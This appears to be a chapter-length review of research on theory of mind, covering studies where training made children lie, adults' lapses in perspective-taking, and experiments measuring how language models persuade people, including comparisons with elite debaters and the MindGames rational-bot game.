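The best evidence that theory of mind changes behaviour comes from a study in which Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues taught it to young children. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) began with a game of hide-and-seek. A child of about three hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by lying.

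The researchers kept the 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds of the game and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had six sessions of theory-of-mind training, one every other day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an exercise in which a child guessed that a pencil box held pencils, discovered that it didn't, and then had to work out what somebody else would expect to find in it. The control group practised reasoning about quantities and physical things. When the children played the game again, the trained group began to lie consistently, while the control group lied much less. The difference lasted more than a month.

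The correlational studies could only compare children who already scored high with children who already scored low, and these children also differed in self-control, vocabulary and upbringing. Random assignment balances such differences between groups on average. None of the children had lied in the game before the training, which also rules out reverse causation. Both groups did exercises with a friendly adult, so attention and practice at being tested are poor explanations. In the notation of causal inference, the correlational studies estimate P(lies | high score), whereas Ding and colleagues estimated P(lies | *do*(training)).

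But the experimenters manipulated training, which may change several things at once. The pencil box is a trick that an adult plays on a child, so a three-year-old might learn from it that tricking people is allowed. Children trained on quantities would have had less reason to think so. A third group that watched harmless tricks without discussing what anyone believed would separate this explanation from improved theory of mind. Children could also win the game with a simple rule, "point to the empty cup", though both groups had the same chance to discover it. In a later experiment, published in 2018, Ding and colleagues trained children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game, and the children's theory of mind improved, which suggests that the influence runs in both directions.

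Gao and colleagues ran a similar study with 66 children aged nine and ten in Shaoxing, China. A researcher gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag, said that she had chosen it personally, and asked how the child liked it. The study included only children who told her the truth at first. After four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstandings, bluffs and persuasion, the trained children averaged 0.81 on a two-point scale of polite lying, compared with 0.21 for the control group. Six months later the difference had disappeared. The trained group's theory-of-mind scores also rose from 3.9 to 6.5 out of 8, then fell back to 3.8.

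The lying faded along with the scores, which fits a causal account. But the lessons used the same kind of stories as the test, which makes the jump in scores hard to interpret. One student teacher also taught all the trained children while another taught all the controls, so assigning the children at random could not rule out an effect of the teacher. Even two weeks after the lessons, when the trained group was still well ahead, the rise in a child's score explained only about 6% of the variation in lying.

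### Having the ability and using it

Three-year-olds who had just learned about false beliefs used what they had learned, but adults who have understood false beliefs for decades sometimes don't. In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) sat each participant at a grid of small shelves opposite a "director", who told them which objects to move. The participant had earlier hidden an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a bag, and knew that the director didn't know what it was. A cassette tape stood on a shelf that both could see. When the director said to move the tape, she could only mean the cassette.

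About seven in ten participants nevertheless tried to move the bag at least once in four such trials. In a second experiment, participants still made this kind of error when they believed the director was mistaken about what was in the bag. All of these adults would surely have passed the Sally task. They would have said no if someone had stopped the game to ask whether the director knew about the sticky tape.

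This result is easy to exaggerate. In other eye-tracking experiments, listeners took some account of what the speaker could see as soon as an instruction began, although objects hidden from the speaker still distracted them. Paula Rubio-Fernández argued in 2017 that people can succeed at games like this through selective attention, ignoring the hidden objects without thinking about the director's mind at all. Her argument weakens success as evidence of theory of mind, but it does much less to explain away the failures, since the participants had the relevant knowledge about the director and acted against it.

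Performance also depends on the social situation. In three studies, Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found that young preschoolers were better at planting a false belief in someone's mind when cooperating than when competing. Their memory and executive function showed no such difference. Adults also did better when cooperating, even after the researchers accounted for the adults' feelings about deception. A psychologist could therefore reach quite different conclusions about what the same child can do, depending on which setting the test used.

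In *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed an explanation for this kind of unevenness. They compare tracking beliefs with judging quantities. Infants, animals and adults can all tell at a glance that one pile has many more berries than another, but only people who have learned to count can say that it has 37, and counting takes effort. Similarly, they suggest, a quick system keeps track of simple facts, such as where someone last encountered an object. This system takes little effort but is inflexible. For instance, it could not represent that Lois Lane believes Superman can fly but doesn't believe Clark Kent can, because they are the same man. A slower system, which develops later, can handle any belief but takes up attention and memory, so people use it selectively.

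On this account, a false-belief question prompts the child to do effortful thinking about a mind, whereas in everyday life people usually decide for themselves whether to do it. A score would then show what people can do when prompted to think about a mind, but their behaviour would also depend on how often they do so unprompted. That difference alone would keep the correlations between test scores and popularity low. Adults will make the effort when a task demands it, and they did moderately well in MindGames even when they had to find out what their target knew and valued.

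The main objection is that much of the evidence for the quick system has replicated poorly. This evidence comes from where infants and adults look while they watch someone with a false belief. In 2018, Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential experiments of this kind with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed confounds. If the quick system doesn't exist, people either reason about minds with effort or rely on habits and attention. The proposal's other claim, that explicit reasoning about beliefs takes effort and people often skip it, doesn't depend on those experiments.

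### One ability or several

In *Minimal Coherence Among Varied Theory of Mind Measures in Childhood and Adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave a range of theory of mind tests to preschoolers, older children and adults, and found minimal correlations between the tests at every age. If theory of mind were a single ability, people who did well on one test should also do well on the others.

Poor measurement doesn't explain why the correlations between theory-of-mind tests are close to zero. If nearly everyone got full marks, the few remaining differences between people would be mostly luck, but Warnell and Redcay found a normal spread of scores. Ordinary noise isn't enough either. By the formula above, two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of only 0.5, should still correlate at 0.5. For the correlation to be close to zero, the tests would have to be so unreliable that they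 could hardly predict anything, yet theory-of-mind scores do weakly predict popularity, helping and lying.

The other possibility is that "theory of mind" refers to several abilities. Different tests should then predict different behaviour, and there is some evidence that they do. In the cake experiment, understanding feelings predicted persuasion, but understanding beliefs did not. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children who understood that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it, went on to lie more. False-belief understanding did not predict later lying. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' experiment, where training on false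 beliefs led to lying. The training may have worked by teaching the simpler lesson that other people don't know everything the child knows, which is all a child needs to understand to win the candy. With several abilities tested in fewer than a hundred children, some of the pattern could be chance.

The order in which children pass theory of mind tests does not establish that the tests measure a single ability. In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter gave 184 children a series of tests that most children pass in a fixed order, from understanding that people have different desires, through false beliefs, to sarcasm. This order would make sense if each step built on the one before, but autistic children take the steps in a different order, which would be hard to explain if each step required the last. Separate skills can also develop in a fixed order, as when children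 learn to walk before they learn to read.

Theory of mind is therefore better understood as several abilities under one name, though unreliable tests surely lower the correlations further. A single score still has some value for people because all these abilities improve as children grow up, so a child who passes the Sally task is usually ahead in other respects too, compared with a younger child who fails it. A language model doesn't go through a childhood in which these abilities develop together, so its score on one test is an even weaker guide to how it would do on another.

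## What produces success in open-ended persuasion

Test scores only indirectly measure how well someone uses an understanding of other people, so some researchers study persuasion, where that understanding should help. Language models are very persuasive, outperforming even champion debaters in written conversation. It is much harder to determine why they succeed and whether understanding the listener contributes.

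### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations" at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then spends ten minutes in a text chat with a persuader who argues for the statement, and afterward rates her agreement at 60.

Some of those 12 points may have nothing to do with the arguments. Answering a question twice can change the answer, which is one of the confounds on Campbell and Stanley's list, and chatting with a friendly stranger might make anyone more agreeable. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control conversation, such as a chat with an AI about something other than politics. They then calculate:

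persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control conversation

If the persuaded group ends at 60 on average and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 percentage points. This is an average movement along the scale and doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the conversation caused the shift, but the size of the shift depends on more than the persuader's skill. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with the same chatbot. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they knew nothing about its purpose, but by only 6.3 points when a card told them what it would argue for and quoted its instructions. Its abilities were the same in both groups, because it had no information about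 who had seen the card.

The shift also doesn't show how the persuader achieved it, and the same is true of o3's success with people in Moore and colleagues' 2026 experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies in this field report almost only outcomes, such as changes in attitude, and rarely measure the psychological processes behind them.

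### Several ways to win

Maria could persuade her brother Tom to give up meat without thinking about him in particular. She could tell him a fact he doesn't know, or overwhelm him with dozens of facts. She could repeat the speech about factory farming that worked on her friends. She could also rely on rhetoric, such as speaking with great warmth and confidence or telling a moving story.

Tailoring an argument requires theory of mind, because it means choosing what to say based on who is listening. But associative theory of mind is enough for a simple version. If Maria knows only that Tom is 25 and lives in a city, she can use whatever usually works on young people in cities. She needs causal theory of mind only if she tailors her case to Tom's own reasons, as in the twenty-minute recipe example.

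The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes by which listeners can be persuaded. On the central route, listeners think the arguments through, which the theory calls "elaboration", and the quality of the arguments decides whether they change their minds. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as how expert the speaker seems. The theory holds that changes made by the central route last longer.

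The number of arguments can also be a cue. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who thought the exam would not affect them were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. For students who expected to sit the exam, extra arguments helped only if they were strong.

These routes describe the listener's thinking, so knowing which one worked doesn't tell us whether the persuader had a model of the listener. Maria's stock speech might persuade Tom by the central route if it is sound. If she knows that Tom believes anything a famous chef tells him, she might plan cleverly around that and persuade him by the peripheral route.

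### Counting the facts

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that models persuade people by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing).

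Models told to supply facts were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given the simplest instruction. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values, which depend heavily on the particular listener, did worse than the simplest instruction. This is some evidence that understanding the listener isn't important, though only for what the models of the time could do in about nine minutes. A model that starts by asking questions also has less of the conversation left for arguing.

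Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, the average number of claims and the average persuasive effect had a correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, with a range of 0.23 to 0.38. The correlation is estimated much less precisely, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, because it compares averages for eight instructions rather than tens of thousands of separate conversations.

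Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the instructions must have caused the differences in both claims and persuasion. But this doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion. A model told to supply evidence may also sound more expert and use fewer pleasantries, and either could make it more persuasive.

Accuracy seems to have mattered surprisingly little. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when instructed to supply facts, even though only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods did not themselves increase persuasion, since another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up.

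Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.43 points. In some conversations, the model received the person's first rating and written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models on such information together with details like age, education and party, or used it to select the most promising reply. No method added more than one point. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compare this with an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation.

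That comparison is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it looks. Even without a profile, a model could tailor its replies to the opinions and objections people expressed during the conversation, which usually lasted about seven exchanges. The 0.43 points are the benefit of knowing something about the listener in advance, and a persuader who is good at learning about people during a conversation would need that information least.

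### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared language models with unusually persuasive people. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy issues, and the researchers told the models to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

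The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had advanced from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

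| Persuader | Effect compared with the control conversation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.1. No individual human persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

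The fourth experiment measured donations because giving a higher rating costs listeners nothing. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The amount at stake was small, but this is still better evidence of external validity than another rating would be.

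Most of the change in attitudes did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on listeners who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a value indistinguishable from zero. If the AI had been more persuasive mainly because of the peripheral route, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. There is no sign that it did, but the humans' remaining effect is too uncertain for a useful comparison.

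The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the listener's attitude, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters' messages became longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead, calculated from AI conversations in the same experiments, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

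The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When its replies were held to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

### Does information explain the lead?

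Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by supplying more information. Slowing it down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The coaching results fit this explanation, but they would also fit almost any other theory that predicted a small gain. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, so at the 2025 study's 0.30 points per claim, they should have gained about 0.5 points. They gained 1.0, which is close, but the interval around that figure includes both zero and 2.5.

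The simple version of the explanation fails a tougher test, the cap on length and speed. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. This gap could arise if each extra claim adds less than the one before. The 2026 analysis does use a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

However, this makes the tie with the debaters harder to explain. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies that they made about 4.6 per conversation afterward. The slowed-down AI made about 12. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 to 37 adds 4.2 points, then going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6. The slowed-down AI should therefore have beaten the debaters comfortably.

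So the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim. The study's own statistics weakly support this. When the analysis includes the slowed-down AI, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval, from −0.1 to 3.0, just includes zero. The experiment can't separate two possible explanations. The debaters may have been better at picking the claim that would matter to the person they were talking to, which would be theory of mind, or they may have had better stock arguments, after choosing the issues and preparing for about sixteen hours.

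The cap is also an imperfect test of information, because it limits tailoring too. In 294 words, the AI can answer the objection a listener has just raised, address two others she might have, and ask her a question, but in 55 words it has to choose among these. Under the cap, listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. The larger falls support the information explanation, but the smaller one is what we would expect if the cap had also reduced tailoring.

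Ratings like these are a crude measure in any case. In the donation experiment, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, perhaps only because they felt convinced.

Even if the number of claims drives persuasion, it could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight. Listeners might treat a long list as a peripheral cue that the case is strong. Or more claims might make it likelier that the listener hears the one that would persuade her, in which case making many claims substitutes for understanding her.

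A persuader who makes many claims could succeed without knowing what the listener thinks. Suppose, for illustration, that each listener has one of forty possible worries and each claim answers a different one. A persuader who knows nothing about the listener has a 12.5% chance of answering the right worry with five claims, 30% with twelve, and 92.5% with thirty-seven. A persuader who first asked a question that revealed the worry would need only one claim.

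### Giving the persuader the wrong profile

A better way to isolate tailoring is to vary what the persuader knows about the listener, and random assignment matters a great deal in doing so. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe a series of experiments on political chatbots. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis, but when they added a randomly assigned group that received no personalised answers, they found no significant difference.

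Comparing a tailored message with a generic one doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the message to the reader, because the two also differ in other ways. A model asked to write for a 60-year-old churchgoer may change its tone, be more specific, or drop its best general argument. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) addressed this by adding a group that received messages GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong person. Messages for the right and wrong profiles were written from the same instructions and had the same length, so the systematic difference was whether the profile matched the reader.

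In the experiment, 8,587 Americans each read at most one message of about 200 words. GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about a person, such as age, religion, occupation and party. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to people who read no message.

| Issue | Right profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
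| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The usual summary is that tailoring did not help, since the right profile did no better than no profile. The wrong-profile group makes it possible to split that result in two:

right − none = (right − wrong) + (wrong − none)

−1.37 = 1.71 − 3.08

At face value, fitting the message to the reader gained 1.71 points, but writing for a specific kind of person at all lost 3.08. A comparison without the wrong profile would have hidden the gain. The loss is statistically significant, but the gain is not, except on NATO, where the right profile clearly beat the wrong one.

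However, a message written for the wrong profile may irritate the reader, so the 1.71 points may partly reflect the harm of a bad fit rather than the benefit of a good one. The best designs therefore compare messages written for the right profile, messages written for the wrong one, and generic messages, which helps to separate the two effects.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used all three with appeals for cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers each wrote short posts for people of a particular age, sex, political leaning and religiosity. Participants divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The wrong profile was nearly the reader's opposite, so an older, religious, right-wing man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

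In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals based on the right profile did no better than generic ones, but they did better than appeals based on the wrong profile. In the second, with 642 people, appeals based on the right profile earned 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for appeals based on the wrong profile. This suggests that having the right profile helped. In both experiments, people found GPT-4.5's posts less persuasive when the profile was wrong, while the profile made no clear difference to how they rated the human writers' posts. GPT-4.5 evidently used the profile more than the human writers did.

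Other studies also find a benefit from matching. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that political adverts suited to the reader's personality had a small but consistent advantage across four studies. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage persisted even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. The overall evidence is still mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites similar successes, including an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human opponents after receiving their demographic details, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

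Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of tailoring. Yazan and colleagues tested contextualisation, or presenting a message in terms of the listener's background. Their 407 participants read about an invented city where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same counterarguments with everyone. For some participants, it explained the counterarguments with analogies from their work or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

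The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Contextualisation or warmth alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

This is good evidence that personal touches can backfire, but weak evidence about theory of mind. Knowing that someone is a nurse who likes climbing doesn't help the assistant work out what she believes about a flood barrier, and even if it had known, it could not have chosen different arguments for her. Yazan and colleagues mention other research in which the content of the explanations did differ, to match people's criteria for a decision. The matched explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice in two tasks out of three.

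### What a null result can show

When messages based on the right profile persuade no better than messages based on the wrong one, we can safely conclude only that this persuader got no detectable benefit from this information. It may still be very good at understanding people. A list of demographic facts is a poor guide to anyone's reasons, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have turned it into a stereotype that readers found off-putting. On renewable energy, most people agreed before they read anything, so messages had little room to increase support.

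The 2024 study may also have been too small to detect a benefit from matching messages to people's profiles, since only a tenth of its participants saw a message for the wrong profile. The reported p-value of 0.152 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 4.0 points for this benefit, so the benefit could have been nearly as large as the whole effect of a tailored message. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with two critics that their result was not conclusive evidence against personalised persuasion by AI, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

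There is a deeper limit, which would remain with a perfect persuader and a million participants. Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments. The most it can add is

(average effect if everyone hears the best argument for them) − (average effect if everyone hears the single best argument overall)

Suppose half of all listeners move 10 points when they hear an argument about costs and 2 when they hear one about the climate, and the other half do the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves listeners 6 points on average, while always picking the right one moves them 10. If the figures are 7 and 5, using one argument on everyone still gives an average of 6, but perfect tailoring gives only 7. In the *Science* version of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small benefit of personalisation supports theories that people respond to political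 messages in broadly similar ways. If so, a persuader who understands each listener extremely well would score barely higher than one with a good generic speech.

A clear advantage from having the right profile of the listener would be more informative, because it would show that the persuader had used that information. But associative theory of mind would be enough to produce this advantage. A model trained on millions of political arguments can learn which ones appeal to older religious conservatives without representing what any particular listener believes.

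## Persuading a rational bot

A persuader can win people over with a stock speech, a long list of facts or a confident manner. In 2025, Moore and colleagues prevented these tactics from working by replacing the human listener with a scripted program, the rational bot. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information, and changes its choice only when new facts suit its fixed values, so praise and moving stories have no effect on it. The researchers called the game MindGames and used it again in 2026 to test o3.

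### The rules

A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals. In the scenario on AI policy, each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three attributes: the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader can see all nine of these facts, but the target starts with only five. The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters to get the target to choose one particular proposal, and human persuaders earn an extra dollar if they succeed. Four other scenarios work the same way, with proposals about the Moon, ocean energy, education, and meat in a school canteen.

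The bot's likes and dislikes are just numbers. An attribute has a value of +1 if the bot "likes" it, −1 if it "dislikes" it and 0 if it is indifferent. An increase in an attribute also counts as +1, a decrease as −1 and no effect as 0. The bot scores each proposal by adding up three products:

score = Σ (value of the attribute × effect on the attribute)

An effect the bot doesn't know about counts as 0. The bot chooses the proposal with the highest score, and if several tie, it keeps the one it preferred first.

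The bot's values vary from game to game and can be very strange. In one game the bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. A persuader who assumes that everybody wants better schools will push this bot in the wrong direction, so knowing what most people like doesn't help much.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checks the persuader's messages to the bot for disclosures, which tell the target a fact about a proposal, and appeals, which ask what the target knows or values. The bot then sends a scripted reply that repeats any facts it has just received and answers any questions. If GPT-4o finds neither, the bot replies that it is a perfectly rational agent. The bot treats every fact it receives as true, and the game blocks false ones. A calculation, not GPT-4o, determines which proposal the bot chooses.

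In the Revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows the five facts the target knows and the three values it holds. In the Hidden condition, the screen omits this information, and the persuader has to ask the target for it.

Moore and colleagues used a program to generate 10,000 games with the same structure and drew 100 at random. The target always starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learns all four missing facts, it switches to another proposal that the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns the right two facts and not the wrong ones.

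### A worked game

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The proposals have these effects:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (hidden from the target) | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 (hidden from the target) | +1 (hidden from the target) |
| C | −1 (hidden from the target) | 0 | +1 |

The target initially has information about only one benefit, C's effect on trust, so it starts by choosing C. The next table gives the target's scores as the persuader reveals more information.

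| What the persuader tells the target | A | B | C | The target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A's speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, by the tie rule |
| C's safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, by the tie rule |
| A's speed and C's safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four hidden facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Hearing that A speeds up development brings A level with C, but under the tie rule the bot stays with C until it also hears that C reduces safety. A target that broke ties in the persuader's favour would switch after the first fact. B is included to penalise persuaders who reveal too much, because it is the best proposal for this target.

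In the Revealed condition, a persuader can do these calculations before writing anything and win with a single message. In the Hidden condition, the persuader first has to realise that the target may know and want different things, then ask, judge when the answers are enough, pick the two useful facts, and say nothing about B. Moore and colleagues see this sequence as typical of the planning Ho and colleagues described.

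However, this particular game can be won more easily. The persuader could ask only which proposal the target prefers, hear that it is C, then state every fact about A and C without mentioning B. A would end on 1 and both B and C on 0, and the persuader would have learned nothing about what the target values. This wouldn't work in every game the rules allow, because a hidden fact about A may count against A. But it is the kind of shortcut the bot was supposed to rule out, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for chance doesn't exclude simple strategies.

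At least one human winner in the Hidden condition played a bit like this. The player asked what the bot was choosing and what it liked, then compared A with C on two attributes until the bot switched. The player never asked what the bot knew or mentioned B.

### What random talk would win

Although there are three proposals, a persuader's chance of winning by luck is much lower than one in three, because a persuader who says nothing always loses, and so does one who says everything. Moore and colleagues therefore imagine a persuader who states a randomly chosen fact from the nine, n times, possibly repeating some. Two of the nine are necessary, two are fatal, and the target already knows the other five.

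The chance that none of the n picks is fatal is (7/9)^n. If none is, each pick was one of the seven remaining facts. The chance that every pick missed the first necessary fact is (6/7)^n, and it is the same for the second. Subtracting both from 1 removes the cases where the picks missed both facts twice over, so (5/7)^n has to go back in. Multiplying the two parts gives:

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

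With two picks, the persuader wins 2.5% of the time. The win rate peaks at about 7.5% with six picks. It then falls to 4.9% with ten, because each extra fact is more likely to hurt than help. Moore and colleagues rounded the peak up to 10% for their statistical tests on the bot.

The formula is a little too strict for the worked game. It counts a game as lost if the persuader reveals either of B's hidden facts, but one of them alone only ties B with A, and the bot stays with A if it already prefers A. Counting those wins raises the figure for six facts, stated one at a time, from 7.5% to about 12% or more. Even a test against 10% might therefore be too easy to pass, which matters for any persuader that wins between 10% and 15% of its games.

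### How people and models did

The 2025 study recruited 124 people in the United States, who played 202 Hidden games and 199 Revealed games. The 2026 study had o3 play about 200 games in each condition and compared its results with those of the same people. The human figures in both papers therefore come from one experiment, so the second paper does not replicate them. Reusing the data is less of a problem here than it would be with human targets, because the bot follows the same script every time.

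| Persuader and condition | Games won | Appeals per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People, Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| o3, Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The researchers predicted, before collecting the data, that o3 would beat chance in the Hidden condition, but it did not. Five facts disclosed at random would win 7.4% of games, so o3's 6% is about what we would expect if it had chosen its facts blindly. People disclosed only two or three facts per game, which would win between 2.5% and 4.9% of games at random. They won 29%, so many of them were clearly choosing their facts well.

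People's results varied greatly, from never persuading the bot to persuading it in every game they played. On average, people had won no games after their first message, 20% after their third and 29% after their eighth, so continuing the conversation helped them somewhat. The 2025 models did about as well after one message as after eight.

The main model in the 2025 study was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. It won 78% of its Revealed games, but the paper's results imply two different win rates for its Hidden games. The rate is 18% based on the reported 11-point advantage for people, and 10% based on the reported 68-point gain for o1-preview in the Revealed condition. A later comparison gives 20%. The paper's test found no significant difference between o1-preview's Hidden win rate and the 10% benchmark. So o3 did worse than o1-preview in both conditions, although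 it was newer.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, won around 70% of its Revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. The researchers had them write a short plan before each message, but they don't reason at length before answering as reasoning models do. In the Hidden condition, all of these models did about as badly as o1-preview. Longer reasoning evidently helps a model choose which facts to disclose when it can see the target's values, but it did not lead these models to find out those values when they were hidden.

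Oddly, people did no better when the screen showed them everything. They scored 22% in the Revealed condition and 29% in the Hidden condition, though the difference could be chance. Moore and colleagues suggest that the game overloads players' memory, since they have to track up to seventeen items: the nine facts, the five that the target knows and the target's three values. The researchers also suspect that many players didn't fully take in the instructions. An error also meant that they had to rerun the human Revealed games later, so people in the two conditions did not all play at the same time.

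The obvious explanation for the 22% is that most adults can use someone's stated wishes to persuade them, but the game makes this ability hard to show. Anyone who accepts this explanation for the human failures should at least consider it for o3's.

People also had two advantages over the models. They could play up to five games, and some began to win after the first, presumably because they had learned how the bot behaves, while each model started every game with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers also excluded human games with very short messages or hasty turns, which probably removed some of the least attentive players.

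### Whether the bot registered the messages

A persuader might ask a good question and get a useless reply because GPT-4o failed to recognise it as a question. To check this, Moore and colleagues had one person label 74 messages, drawn at random from the 9,088 that persuaders sent in the 2026 study's three experiments, two of which had human targets. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 89% of the messages for disclosures and 95% for appeals.

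Those percentages overstate how well GPT-4o detected disclosures and appeals, because most messages contained no disclosure or no appeal and were easy to label. GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 disclosures the person found and three of the 17 appeals. It almost never labeled a message as containing a disclosure or an appeal when the person found none. The audit also checked only whether a message contained a disclosure or an appeal, not whether GPT-4o had identified the right fact, which matters because the outcome of the game depends on two facts.

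Still, these errors are unlikely to explain o3's result. Missed disclosures would lower scores in both conditions, and o3 won 65% of its Revealed games with the same classifier. Missed appeals would lower scores mainly in the Hidden condition, but GPT-4o registered 4.7 appeals per game from o3. The bot also repeats every fact it has registered, so an attentive persuader can notice a gap and try again. The errors probably lowered everyone's scores somewhat. If o3 phrases its questions less directly than people do, the errors may have lowered its Hidden score more than theirs, but 74 messages from three experiments are too few to tell.

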